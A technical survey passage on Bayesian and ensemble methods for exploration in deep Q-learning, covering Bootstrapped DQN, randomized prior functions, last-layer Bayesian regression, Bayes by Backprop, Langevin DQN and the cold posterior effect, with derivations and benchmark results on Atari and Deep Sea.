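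Only Bootstrapped DQN succeeded on long chains in tests with three random seeds per setting and a limit of 2,000 episodes. The same network failed when it drew a new head at every step, followed a majority vote of the heads, or used $\epsilon$-greedy exploration. These variants differed only in how they chose actions, which is good evidence that Bootstrapped DQN succeeded because it kept the same head across steps. Success also depended somewhat on the state encoding. With a one-hot code, in which each state switches on a single input, two of ten seeds failed to learn within 2,000 episodes.

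The gains on Atari were smaller. Osband and colleagues ran 49 games for 200 million frames each. Bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores 30% faster than DQN on average, but its peak scores were about the same. Compared with their own Double DQN agent, its best score was higher in 24 games, lower in 24 and tied in Pong. It scored 855 on Breakout against Double DQN's 437, but 9,083 on Seaquest against 19,184. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, Bootstrapped DQN found the first key after 20 million frames, whereas DQN never scored. It did not learn from this, and its best score was 100, against a human score of 4,753.

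The speed of learning also depends on how the gradients are scaled. Ten heads send ten sets of gradients into the shared layers, which in effect raises the learning rate there, so the main version divides these gradients by ten. On 14 games, a normalised measure of reward during the first 20 million frames was 0.35 for DQN and 0.41 for this version. Without the division it was 0.62, although in some games the agent then settled early on a poor policy. The comparison includes no DQN with a similarly raised learning rate, so part of the larger gain may come from the higher rate rather than from better exploration.

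The Atari agents were not strictly bootstrapped. Changing the probability that a head trained on a given transition hardly affected performance, so Osband and colleagues trained every head on all the data. They suggest this works partly because Atari is deterministic, so one observation of a transition is correct and there is no noise for resampling to reveal. In an environment with random outcomes, the heads might well need to train on different samples of the data.

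### Agreement without evidence

Resampling can only reuse rewards the agent has already received. Osband and colleagues illustrated this in 2018 with eleven points evenly spaced from −1 to 1, all labelled 0 except the rightmost, which was labelled 5. A plain ensemble of small networks fitted the points exactly, and its predictions had almost no spread, even far outside the data. A bootstrapped ensemble's predictions spread out to the right of the data because some resamples omit the point labelled 5. To the left, they stayed close to zero because every label on that side is 0 in every resample.

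An agent that has never received a reward is in the same position everywhere. Their remedy gives each ensemble member a randomized prior function, a second network $p_k$ with random weights that training never changes:

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_{\theta_k}(s,a) + \beta\, p_k(s,a)$$

Here $f_{\theta_k}$ is the trained network and $\beta$ sets the scale of the prior. The same sum appears in the TD target, and gradient descent adjusts $\theta_k$ until the sum fits the target. If an action's value is 0 according to the data and the prior contributes 3, the trained network learns −3. In an unfamiliar state, the network has not been trained to cancel the prior, so one member's total might be 4 and another's −2. The members' estimates therefore agree where they have data and generally differ elsewhere, even if every reward so far has been zero.

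The improvement from random priors can be modest. Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, fitted ten-member ensembles to points arranged in a ring with an empty centre, and measured how much the members' predictions disagreed. Random priors raised the disagreement from 0.29 to 0.54 in the centre and from 0.06 to 0.14 on the ring, so the ratio of disagreement in the unfamiliar region to that in the familiar one fell from 4.8 to 3.8.

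### The case in which the method is exact

For a linear model with Gaussian noise, this recipe produces exact samples from the posterior. Let the labels be $y = X\theta + \varepsilon$, where each row of $X$ is an input and each noise term has variance $\sigma^2$, and let the prior on $\theta$ be Gaussian with mean $\bar\theta$ and covariance $\lambda I$. With

$$A = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X + \frac{1}{\lambda}I$$

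the posterior is Gaussian with mean $A^{-1}\left(X^\top y/\sigma^2 + \bar\theta/\lambda\right)$ and covariance $A^{-1}$.

To get one sample by optimisation, add fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every label, giving $\tilde y$, and draw one $\tilde\theta$ from the prior. Then fit the noisy labels while pulling the weights towards that draw:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\; \lVert \tilde y - X\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\lVert \theta-\tilde\theta\rVert^2$$

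Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\hat\theta = A^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top\tilde y + \frac{1}{\lambda}\tilde\theta\right)$$

This is a linear function of Gaussian variables, so it is itself Gaussian. Its mean is the posterior mean, because $\tilde y$ averages to $y$ and $\tilde\theta$ averages to $\bar\theta$. Its covariance is

$$A^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^4}X^\top(\sigma^2 I)X + \frac{1}{\lambda^2}\lambda I\right)A^{-1} = A^{-1}A\,A^{-1} = A^{-1}$$

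which is the posterior covariance.

The additive prior function comes from the change of variable $\theta = \tilde\theta + \varphi$. The prediction becomes the fixed function $X\tilde\theta$ plus a trained function $X\varphi$, and the penalty becomes $\lVert\varphi\rVert^2$. Fitting a correction on top of a fixed random function therefore gives the same sample as regularising the weights towards a random draw.

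A case with one unknown number makes this easy to check. Take prior mean 0, prior variance 1, noise variance 1, and three observations averaging 2. Then $A = 3+1 = 4$, so the posterior mean is $6/4 = 1.5$ and the variance is 0.25. By the sampling route,

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\tilde y_1+\tilde y_2+\tilde y_3+\tilde\theta}{4}$$

which has mean $6/4 = 1.5$ and variance $4/16 = 0.25$. If the noisy labels came out as 2.5, 1.1 and 2.8 and the prior draw as −1.2, the sample would be 1.3. The additive route gives the same answer, with a trained correction of 2.5 on top of −1.2.

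Both sources of randomness are necessary to get the correct variance of 1/4. Without noise on the labels, the variance would be 1/16, and without the prior draw it would be 3/16. With no observations, the prior draw is the only source of variance.

Several steps of the derivation fail in a deep Q-network. A network's output is not linear in its weights, so the fitted weights are no longer a linear function of Gaussian noise, and gradient descent may stop at any of many solutions. The change of variable also fails, because adding two networks' weights is not the same as adding their outputs. In practice, Osband and colleagues use a loss with no explicit penalty on the correction, and they replace Gaussian noise of known variance with coin-flip masks. Most seriously, the derivation assumes fixed labels, but a TD target includes the ensemble member's own estimate of the next state's value, which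 changes during training and involves a maximum over actions. Osband and colleagues describe the linear result as a sanity check, and the evidence for using the method in deep networks is experimental.

### Deep Sea

Deep Sea is an $N \times N$ grid. The agent starts at the top left and falls one row per step, moving left or right. Which of its two actions moves it right is chosen at random for each cell and then fixed. Each move right gives a reward of $-0.01/N$, except the last, which gives 1. The best policy goes right every time and earns about 0.99, while every other policy earns zero or less. An agent that relies on the rewards it has seen will learn to avoid going right, and random exploration needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes to find the final reward.

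Osband and colleagues compared ensembles of 20 members on grids of size $N = 5$ to $60$, with up to 500,000 episodes and five seeds. One ensemble had no prior, one had a penalty that pulled each member's weights towards their random starting values, and one had additive prior functions. All three beat $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, but only the ensemble with additive priors worked on large grids, and its learning time grew roughly as $N^3$. At $N = 60$, $N^3$ is 216,000, while $2^N$ is about $10^{18}$. The weight penalty gave little or no benefit over having no prior, even though the two kinds of prior are equivalent in the linear case. Osband and colleagues suggest that penalising a very large number of weights gives poor control over a few outputs.

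Adding ensemble members improved performance, with diminishing returns. The scale of the priors, $\beta$, also mattered. In one task, the agent must swing up a pole, earns reward only while the pole is balanced and is penalised for moving the cart. With small priors, the agent learned to stay still, while large priors took longer for the data to overcome. Only the ensemble with additive priors earned a positive total reward on this task. The task has continuous inputs, so the benefit is not confined to grids.

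Vashishtha repeated the Deep Sea test at $N = 20$ with ten seeds and 10,000 episodes. An ensemble of 20 heads with random priors needed 5,210 episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 604. Neither an ordinary DQN nor a DQN with Bayesian regression on its last layer found the reward in any run. Vashishtha's method, DP-DQN, needed 602 episodes. It uses a single network and represents the prior as invented training data. Before each episode it draws 50 invented transitions with random states and random rewards between 0 and 1, trains briefly on these alongside real ones, and then follows the resulting value function for the whole episode. Without the invented transitions it failed in all ten runs.

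That result supports the need for some kind of prior, but it does not show why DP-DQN was faster. DP-DQN's invented rewards are never negative, which favours exploration, whereas a random network can lower a value as easily as raise it. DP-DQN also used a normalisation layer to stabilise training.

Success on Deep Sea is weak evidence of how random priors handle unfamiliar states in other tasks. Diaz-Bone and colleagues observe that the task's one-hot inputs make almost any random prior a useful signal of novelty, because no state resembles another. In their test on a 50 by 50 grid with rewards removed, an ensemble with random priors covered little more of the grid than an agent that explored by varying its actions at random. But they allowed only 10,000 episodes. If learning time grows with the cube of the grid's side length, Vashishtha's figure implies that a grid of this size would take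 about 80,000, so the two findings are compatible.

### Members that learn from one another's data

In an ensemble of ten, each member chooses the actions in about a tenth of the episodes but learns from all of them. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects the individual members. They trained Bootstrapped DQN on 55 Atari games, with ten separate networks, no masks and no prior functions. They then evaluated the trained ensemble both by majority vote and by letting a single random member play each episode.

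Individual ensemble members did worse than an ordinary Double DQN agent in most games, although both had the same amount of data and the same network size. Voting made up the difference in many games. In most of the games where the voting ensemble beat Double DQN, its individual members scored well below Double DQN, so most of the advantage there came from voting. Osband and colleagues also evaluated Bootstrapped DQN by vote in their 2016 Atari experiments, so some of the apparent benefit of exploration in those results probably came from combining ten policies.

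To find the cause, Lin and colleagues trained pairs of Double DQN agents on identical batches from one shared buffer. One agent played 90% of the episodes and the other 10%, so any gap in performance had to come from the share of the data each had generated. The agent that played 10% did much worse, and the gap was about as large as the one between Double DQN and the ensemble's members. The two gaps also tended to be large in the same games. An agent that seldom plays, like an offline agent, has few chances to correct its overestimates of how good some actions are.

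Lin and colleagues suggest that the wider range of experience still helped, because ensemble members outperformed the agent that played 10% of the episodes, even though the members' data came from more policies unlike their own.

Larger replay buffers did not reliably close the gap in the four Atari games tested. Smaller ensembles and more shared layers improved the individual members but made them more alike, which reduced the gain from voting. A better remedy was to give each network extra outputs that learn the other members' value functions. These outputs never choose actions and are used only to improve the network's internal features. This raised individual members' scores while keeping the ensemble diverse, and with voting it gave the best results of the methods compared.

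Lin and colleagues measured scores, not the quality of the uncertainty estimates, but their finding is still relevant to those estimates. A member's values for the actions it rates highest may be wrong because it has not tried them enough itself. Members' values can then differ even in situations that the ensemble as a whole has visited often.

### A common notation for sampled value functions

Later work describes ensembles as one case of an epistemic neural network, a network whose output $f_\theta(x,z)$ depends on a random index $z$ as well as the input $x$. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) writes an ensemble of $K$ networks in this form by drawing $z$ uniformly from $1,\dots,K$ and using it to select a member. Each fixed $z$ gives one complete value function, which an agent follows for an episode.

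The index also allows tests of joint predictions, which are the probabilities a model assigns to several outcomes together. Suppose a model assigns heads a probability of one half. If the model treats the coin as fair, the probability that two tosses match should be one half. If it instead assigns equal probability to a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin, the probability of a match should be one. The single-toss predictions are identical in both cases, so only the joint prediction distinguishes randomness in the toss from uncertainty about the coin.

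In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) introduced the epinet, a small network that takes $z$ as an input and adds its output to that of a conventional network. They found that it gave better joint predictions than ensembles of hundreds of members, with far less computation. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports that the advantage over ensembles persists when the test images differ from the training images. That result is for image classification, where the labels are fixed, so it leaves open how an epinet behaves with TD targets.

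### The prior as noise in the TD target

TD targets cause a specific problem for prior functions. Diaz-Bone and colleagues identified it in September 2026 and proposed a remedy as part of DEVOTE, an exploration method. Write $g$ for the fixed prior, now including its scale, and $f$ for the trained network, with $f^-$ for its frozen copy. The TD error is

$$r + \gamma\,(f^- + g)(s',a',z) - (f+g)(s,a,z) = \tilde r + \gamma f^-(s',a',z) - f(s,a,z)$$

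$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\, g(s',a',z) - g(s,a,z)$$

The trained network therefore does ordinary TD learning with an altered reward $\tilde r$. If the true reward is 0, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the prior is 2 in the current state and −1 in the next, the altered reward is −2.99. On the next step it might be large and positive.

The prior would cause no error in a perfect learner, because $f = Q - g$ satisfies the equation exactly and cancels the prior. But a real network has to learn this cancellation from its own changing estimates. Any remaining error acts like a reward, and TD learning passes it back to earlier states.

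Diaz-Bone and colleagues divide the estimate into parts:

$$Q(s,a,z) = b(s,a) + h(s,a,z) + c(s,a,z) + g(s,a,z)$$

The base network $b$ estimates the mean value, the corrector $c$ learns to cancel the prior, and $h$ carries uncertainty back from later states. Each has its own term in the loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r+\gamma b^-(s',a') - b(s,a)\right)^2 + \left((c+g)(s,a,z)\right)^2 + \left(\gamma(h^-+c^-+g)(s',a',z) - h(s,a,z)\right)^2\right]$$

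The base network learns from rewards without seeing the prior at all. The sum $c+g$ goes to zero on states and actions in the data, and elsewhere some of the prior is left over. Once $h$ has converged,

$$(h+c+g)(s,a,z) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,(c+g)(s_t,a_t,z)\right]$$

where the sum runs over the states and actions that follow from $s$ and $a$. The standard deviation of this quantity over $z$ is the epistemic uncertainty. A familiar state that leads to an unexplored corridor is thus uncertain, as it should be. The structure resembles the uncertainty Bellman equation, except that what travels back is a signed leftover for each $z$ instead of a variance.

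Expanding the ordinary TD loss gives these three squares plus products between the parts. The products allow an error in one part to offset an error in another, which is how the prior gets into the reward estimate. The separated loss drops the products. Diaz-Bone and colleagues show that a solution of the separated loss also minimises the ordinary one if the networks are flexible enough and the targets are frozen.

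The separation removes the part of the posterior variance that came from label noise in the linear derivation. The corrector's target, $-g$, contains no noise, so the leftover can vanish after a few visits even if the rewards are highly random and their average is still poorly known.

The choice of prior also matters. In the curve-fitting task where a plain ensemble's spread collapsed between clusters of data, adding ordinary random networks as priors did not prevent the collapse. Those priors were almost straight lines over the range of inputs, so when the trained networks cancelled them at the data points, they also cancelled them in the gaps. DEVOTE instead uses sums of random cosine waves, with a length-scale that sets how quickly the prior varies. Ensembles with these priors kept their spread in the gaps.

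Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested the priors on eight standard regression datasets. They sorted each dataset by one input and held out the middle third as unfamiliar data. The averages were as follows.

| Method | AUROC | Correlation between uncertainty and error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble, no prior | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Random ReLU networks as priors | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Random cosine priors, length-scale 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 |
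| Random cosine priors, length-scale 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |

The cosine priors were best at detecting unfamiliar points, while the plain bootstrap was best at ranking errors. One likely reason is that the prior and corrector did not use the labels in this test, so their uncertainty could not reflect how hard a label was to predict. For the AUROC figures, a held-out point counted as unfamiliar only if the model's error there was larger than 90% of its errors on familiar points, so the figures do not show whether uncertainty stays low on new inputs that the model handles well.

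To test the separated loss itself, they froze a partly trained policy and trained only the value estimates, for two million steps with three seeds. They compared the estimates with average returns from simulated rollouts, at states ranging from common to very rare under that policy. On the pole swing-up task, the separated loss improved both the AUROC and the correlation with error at every length-scale tried. On a simulated running cheetah, it improved both only at length-scales of 2.5 and above. Uncertainty on the pole task was nearly the same in familiar and rare states with the ordinary loss, but with the separated loss it fell in familiar states and stayed high in rare ones. The value estimates in some rare states were still poor, and the true value sometimes lay more than one standard deviation away. The environment never changed in these tests, so they measure detection of rarely visited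 states, not behaviour after a shift.

For exploration, DEVOTE makes one more change and passes back the absolute size of the leftover. This worked better in practice, but adding up sizes along a path overstates long-range uncertainty, as adding standard deviations does, so the result is better read as a novelty bonus than as an error bar. In reward-free tests with five seeds, DEVOTE visited more of a spiral maze and of the cheetah's range of speeds than any of the four comparison methods, and it matched the best of them on Deep Sea.

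These value estimates come from soft actor-critic, a continuous-control method whose TD target uses an action chosen by a separate policy network instead of a maximum over actions. In a DQN, the maximum would tend to select whichever unfamiliar action has the highest random prior, so the noise might push values upward instead of averaging out. Diaz-Bone and colleagues did not test that case.

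## Bayesian inference on the network's weights

An ensemble represents the posterior with a handful of complete value functions. Another approach is to infer a distribution over the weights of a single network and sample value functions from it. Exact inference over every weight in a DQN is impractical, so these methods use either exact inference for a few weights or approximate inference for all of them.

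### Exact regression on the last layer

The last layer of a DQN is linear. The earlier layers turn the state into a list of features $\phi(s)$, 512 of them in the Atari network, and the Q-value is $\phi(s)^\top w_a$, where each action $a$ has its own weights $w_a$. With the features fixed, finding $w_a$ is a linear regression, for which Bayes' rule has an exact solution. Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar (2018), in *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks*, built an agent called BDQN on this. Let the columns of $\Phi_a$ be the features of the recorded states in which the agent took action $a$, and let $y_a$ be the matching TD targets. With noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a Gaussian prior of mean zero and variance $\sigma_p^2$ on each weight, the posterior covariance and mean are

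$$\Sigma_a = \left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi_a\Phi_a^\top + \frac{1}{\sigma_p^2}I\right)^{-1}, \qquad \bar w_a = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Sigma_a\Phi_a y_a$$

The variance of the Q-value is then $\phi(s)^\top\Sigma_a\,\phi(s)$. BDQN recomputes both quantities every 100,000 steps from 100,000 randomly chosen transitions. For Thompson sampling, it draws new last-layer weights every 1,000 steps, chosen to roughly match the length of an Atari episode. Gradient descent trains the other layers as usual.

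BDQN scored higher than Double DQN on all 15 Atari games tested, with a median ratio of 2.9. The gap overstates the benefit somewhat, because the scores come from training, when Double DQN was still making random moves. In Pong, nearly eliminating those moves raised Double DQN's score from 18.8 to 21, the same as BDQN's. BDQN also used a learning rate ten times higher. At that rate, Double DQN initially learned as fast as BDQN but then deteriorated. Even so, BDQN at least matched Double DQN's published evaluation scores in all 15 games. A Double DQN that explored with dropout did worse than the ordinary version on the four games tried, and sometimes worse than random play.

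Deep Sea isolates exploration, unlike Atari scores, and BDQN, a last-layer method, failed every run of Vashishtha's test there. One explanation is that a last-layer posterior treats the features as known. Suppose there are two features, the prior and noise variances are both 1, and the agent has tried an action nine times, always in states with features $(1,0)$. The posterior variances of the two weights are then 0.1 and 1. If the network gives a new state the features $(0,1)$, the action's value there has variance 1, as it should. But if the network gives the new state the features $(1,0)$, the variance is 0.1, as if the state were familiar, and with features $(0,0)$ it is zero. Training on old states does not teach the network to give new states distinctive features.

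Vashishtha argues that both failures occur in BDQN, and that the covariance reflects older versions of the features, which keep changing. The original design limits this last problem by recomputing the features at each update. However, its TD targets use the posterior mean $\bar w_a$, so they contain no uncertainty about the next state's value, and a frequently visited state looks certain even if it leads somewhere unexplored.

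A one-step task has no next states, which removes this second problem. In Vashishtha's version of the "wheel bandit", the agent sees a random point in a disc and chooses among five options. One always gives a reward of 1. Each of the other four gives 50 in its own quarter of the outer rim and nothing elsewhere. The whole rim contains 19% of the points. Over 1,500 choices, averaged across five seeds, an agent with Bayesian regression on learned features earned 9,592 less total reward than perfect play. The shortfall was 6,895 for an $\epsilon$-greedy agent and 4,309 for a bootstrapped ensemble with random priors. These results support the argument about features, but they do not measure how much each problem contributed on Deep Sea.

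### A Gaussian for every weight

Bayes by Backprop covers all the layers. It gives each weight its own Gaussian distribution, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\log(1+e^{\rho_i})$, and trains the two numbers $\mu_i$ and $\rho_i$ in place of the weight. Each training step draws

$$w_i = \mu_i + \log(1+e^{\rho_i})\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

and then follows the gradient of

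$$\log q(w \mid \mu,\rho) - \log p(w) - \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$$

The average of this quantity over draws is the variational objective used to justify dropout. Ordinary backpropagation can adjust both $\mu$ and $\rho$ because $w$ is a smooth function of them.

*BBQ-Networks* (2017) put this method into a DQN for dialogue systems and explored by Thompson sampling. Adding random actions gave no further benefit. To save computation, the agent does not sample the frozen network's weights when it forms TD targets, on the grounds that it needs uncertainty only for exploration. This has the same drawback as BDQN's use of mean targets and could hurt exploration when rewards are many steps away.

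The method also ignores correlations between weights, which can hide the uncertainty an agent needs. Suppose a familiar state has value $w_1+w_2$ and an unfamiliar one has value $w_1-w_2$. The prior variance of each weight is 1, the noise variance is 1, and the agent has 99 labels for the familiar state. These labels determine the sum of the weights but give no information about their difference. The best approximation with independent weights gives each a variance of 0.01, with the following results.

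| State | Exact posterior variance | Variance with independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, $w_1+w_2$ | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Unfamiliar, $w_1-w_2$ | 2 | 0.02 |

The approximation cannot distinguish the two states. Something similar happened in Vashishtha's ring experiment, where Bayes by Backprop gave a disagreement score of 0.07 in the empty centre and 0.09 on the ring. Its estimated uncertainty was therefore slightly lower where there was no data. Dropout scored 0.36 in the centre and 0.16 on the ring.

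### A side-by-side test on dialogue

Bayes by Backprop did best among the neural networks in the dialogue benchmark of Tegho and colleagues. The state was a list of 268 numbers summarising the system's estimate of what the user wanted, and a dialogue could last up to 25 turns. All the DQNs had two hidden layers, of 130 and 50 units, and trained for up to 4,000 simulated dialogues. The comparison also included GP-SARSA, an older method that represents the value function with a Gaussian process instead of a network.

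One of the variational methods replaced the KL divergence with an $\alpha$-divergence, one of a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. Ordinary variational inference is the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 0. It tends to fit one peak of the posterior, while larger values of $\alpha$ favour an approximation that covers several peaks. The bootstrapped DQN trained all its heads on the same data and worked best with five.

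| Method | Training and testing without errors | Training with 15% errors, testing with 45% |
|---|---|---|
| GP-SARSA | Learned fast and reached a high success rate | Best |
| Bayes by Backprop | Comparable to GP-SARSA | Close second |
| $\alpha$-divergence | No better than Bayes by Backprop in general | Not reported |
| Dropout | No faster than $\epsilon$-greedy DQN | Well behind |
| Concrete dropout | No faster than $\epsilon$-greedy DQN | Well behind |
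| Bootstrapped DQN | No faster than $\epsilon$-greedy DQN | Well behind |
| $\epsilon$-greedy DQN | Baseline | Behind, but nearly level by the end |

The errors simulate misheard speech, and Bayes by Backprop coped well when they increased. However, Tegho and colleagues credit its more stable learning to its KL term, which penalises weights that move away from the prior. This penalty could make a policy more robust without any use of uncertainty. An ordinary DQN also eventually outperformed three methods with uncertainty estimates, which suggests that the estimates themselves were not responsible for the robustness.

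The ranking is almost the reverse of the one on Deep Sea, where bootstrapped ensembles with random priors succeed. The bootstrapped heads in this benchmark had no random priors. The Bayesian agents also drew new weights before every action, so the benchmark did not test whether their posteriors could support a plan lasting many steps.

### A Gaussian around the trained weights

Schmitt and colleagues derive a posterior from an ordinary trained network. Their method, Epistemic Value Estimation, relies on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Under suitable conditions, the theorem says that with enough data the posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on the best-fitting weights $\hat\theta$:

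$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \approx \mathcal{N}\left(\hat\theta,\; \frac{1}{n}\mathcal{I}^{-1}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations and $\mathcal{I}$ is the Fisher information, the average outer product of the gradient of the log-likelihood with itself. It is large for weights that strongly affect how well the network fits the data. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so the agent keeps only the diagonal, a running average $f_i$ of each weight's squared gradient. To draw a value function it sets

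$$\theta'_i = \hat\theta_i + \frac{z_i}{\sqrt{n\omega\,(f_i+\epsilon)}}, \qquad z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

where $\omega$ is an exploration setting and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. With $n = 2{,}500$ and $\omega = 1$, a weight whose squared gradient averages 4 gets a standard deviation of 0.01. One whose squared gradient averages 0.0001 gets a standard deviation of 2. A state that relies on weights the data have hardly touched will therefore have an uncertain value.

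The agent draws one $\theta'$ per episode to choose actions and another at each training step to compute the TD target. The noise in the targets represents uncertainty about later states. When Schmitt and colleagues computed the targets from the trained weights instead, exploration became much worse. This is direct evidence that mean targets are a serious weakness.

They tested the agent on Bsuite, a collection of small tasks that measure separate abilities, using 468 task variations and 30 seeds. The agent performed about as well as an ensemble of 20 networks with random priors, including on the 62 exploration tasks. On a 30 by 30 Deep Sea grid, it reached the reward in more than 70% of 10,000 episodes, while an ordinary DQN failed. They also measured the agent's uncertainty on this grid after 100 episodes of random play. Uncertainty was much higher in states the agent had never visited,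 and tended to decrease with the number of visits. This tests whether the uncertainty can detect unfamiliar states, though in an environment where each state has its own input.

The size of the spread is less trustworthy than its ordering. In exact regression, noisier labels leave more uncertainty, but in this algorithm a higher setting for the noise in returns makes the squared gradients larger and the posterior narrower, because the gradient is not divided by the noise variance. Consistent with this, high settings reduced exploration in the reported experiments. Exploration also dropped dramatically when ordinary ReLU units, whose gradient is exactly zero for negative inputs, were used instead of "leaky" ones, which keep a small slope there.

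### Sampling with noisy gradient descent

Langevin methods do not assume that the posterior has a particular shape. They add random noise to gradient descent, so that the weights keep wandering instead of settling, and spend more time where the posterior is high. Dwaracherla and Van Roy (2020), in *Langevin DQN*, changed the DQN update to

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\nabla\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta;B)}{|B|} + \frac{\psi(\theta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}\right) + \sqrt{\frac{2\alpha}{|\mathcal{D}|}}\;z$$

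where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\mathcal{L}$ is the sum of squared TD errors in a batch $B$ divided by $2\sigma^2$, $\psi$ is the negative logarithm of the prior and $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. The agent always takes the action that its current weights rate highest, and the noise in the weights does the exploring.

The earlier case with posterior mean 1.5 and variance 0.25 shows how this works. With $\epsilon = \alpha/|\mathcal{D}|$ and all the data in each batch, the update is

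$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\epsilon\,(\theta-1.5)}{0.25} + \sqrt{2\epsilon}\;z$$

With a step size $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the weight eventually fluctuates around 1.5 with a variance of 0.255, which is nearly correct. A step size of 0.1 gives a variance of 0.31, so large steps exaggerate the uncertainty.

Successive values of a weight are also correlated, so the agent needs many updates to get a nearly independent sample. At the smaller step size, values 100 updates apart have a correlation of 0.02, but this rises to 0.37 for a weight with no data and a prior variance of 1. The sampler is therefore slowest for the weights that the data constrain least, which matter most for exploration.

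On Deep Sea, Langevin DQN's success rate did rise with the number of updates per step, and it solved far more grids than an ordinary DQN. Dwaracherla and Van Roy tested grids of depth 10 to 20 with five seeds and 5,000 episodes. At depth 10, enough updates brought the median learning time down to about 90 episodes. They changed the noise variance $\sigma^2$ with the depth of the grid, so these results required some tuning to the task.

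They also recorded how much each state's Q-values varied over ten episodes. By episode 40, the Q-values had become fairly certain for states near the bottom left that the agent had visited. They were still uncertain for states near the top left, despite many visits, because those states also led to unexplored parts of the grid. Here, uncertainty about later states spreads to earlier ones because the target network is a copy of the noisy weights.

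A version with five networks worked better for the same amount of computation. At depth 50 it learned much faster than a Bootstrapped DQN of the same size, and further updates helped it but not the bootstrapped agent.

Ishfaq, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Provable and Practical*, make the theoretical case for this approach. They argue that a Gaussian is often a poor substitute for the true posterior over Q-values and that its variance is hard to choose. They prove that, when rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features, a Langevin agent's total loss compared with perfect play is at most of order

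$$d^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the episode length and $T$ is the total number of steps. The average loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero. The theorem allows a failure probability of about 12% or more, though a variant that takes the highest of several samples removes this restriction.

The proof covers only the linear case, where Ishfaq and colleagues show that the sampled weights are themselves Gaussian, so it does not establish an advantage over Gaussian posteriors. Any advantage must come from nonlinear networks, for which the evidence is experimental. Their deep version, Adam LMCDQN, matched or beat other exploration methods on a chain task and several difficult Atari games. It adapts the step size of each weight because plain Langevin sampling moves slowly through the uneven loss surface of a deep network.

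### Sharper posteriors score higher

BDQN, Epistemic Value Estimation and both Langevin agents assume Gaussian TD errors and differ mainly in how they approximate the resulting posterior. van der Vaart and colleagues asked whether that posterior is worth approximating accurately. They raised its density to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature. Setting $T = 1$ leaves the posterior unchanged, and lower temperatures narrow it. At $T = 0$ the sampler searches for the most probable weights. If the model were right, $T = 1$ should perform best.

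Their agent ran ten samplers in parallel with a modern relative of the Langevin method, and explored by Thompson sampling. They tested five temperatures between 0 and 1 on four games from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, with 50 seeds. Lower temperatures clearly gave higher scores, even in Breakout, where they had tuned the agent at $T = 1$. Researchers had already found this pattern, called the cold posterior effect, in image classification. On Deep Sea, where underestimating uncertainty should hurt performance, a set of ten most-probable solutions also beat the actual posterior.

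Part of the effect may come from imperfect tuning. With a Gaussian prior and likelihood, temperature $T$ gives exactly the same posterior as multiplying the noise and prior standard deviations by $\sqrt{T}$. The tuned agent used standard deviations of 0.56 for the noise and 1.68 for the prior, so $T = 0.01$ is equivalent to using 0.056 and 0.168. The ranges in the 90-trial search included both of these smaller values, so a better search at $T = 1$ might have found a narrower posterior and higher scores.

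Tuning cannot explain everything, because the assumed distributions also have the wrong shapes. To test the likelihood, van der Vaart and colleagues trained an ordinary Q-learning agent for 50 million steps in each of 19 environments and collected 8,192 TD errors from each. They matched the mean and standard deviation, then applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test rejected both a normal distribution and an alternative in every environment. The alternative is logistic in the main text but Laplace, with a sharp peak and heavy tails, in the appendix.

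With so many errors, the test can reject a normal distribution when the gap is only about one percentage point, so rejection alone does not show that assuming normality does harm. The large differences in shape between environments, which remained after rescaling, are more serious because a single likelihood will probably not suit them all. The distribution also narrowed during training.

### Why a better approximation does not help

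The likelihood and the prior determine the posterior, so if the likelihood is wrong, even a perfect sampler will draw from the wrong distribution.

Errors that TD targets share are one example. Suppose an agent has 100 labels for an action, each with independent noise of variance 25. A likelihood that treats them as independent gives a posterior standard deviation of 0.5, as before. But suppose every label also includes the same mistake in the frozen network's estimate of the next state, with variance 4. The true uncertainty is then

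$$\sqrt{\frac{25}{100}+4} \approx 2.1$$

More labels reduce only the first term. An exact method would give 0.5, while a crude one might give 1 and happen to be closer to the truth. This is one way a less accurate approximation could produce a better agent.

The likelihood also affects what the network learns to estimate. If a reward is 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, its mean is 1. A Gaussian likelihood leads to an estimate of 1, which is the correct Q-value. A Laplace likelihood penalises the absolute error and leads to the median, 0. Van der Vaart and colleagues point out that a wrong likelihood can put the posterior in the wrong place as well as give it the wrong width, even with unlimited data.

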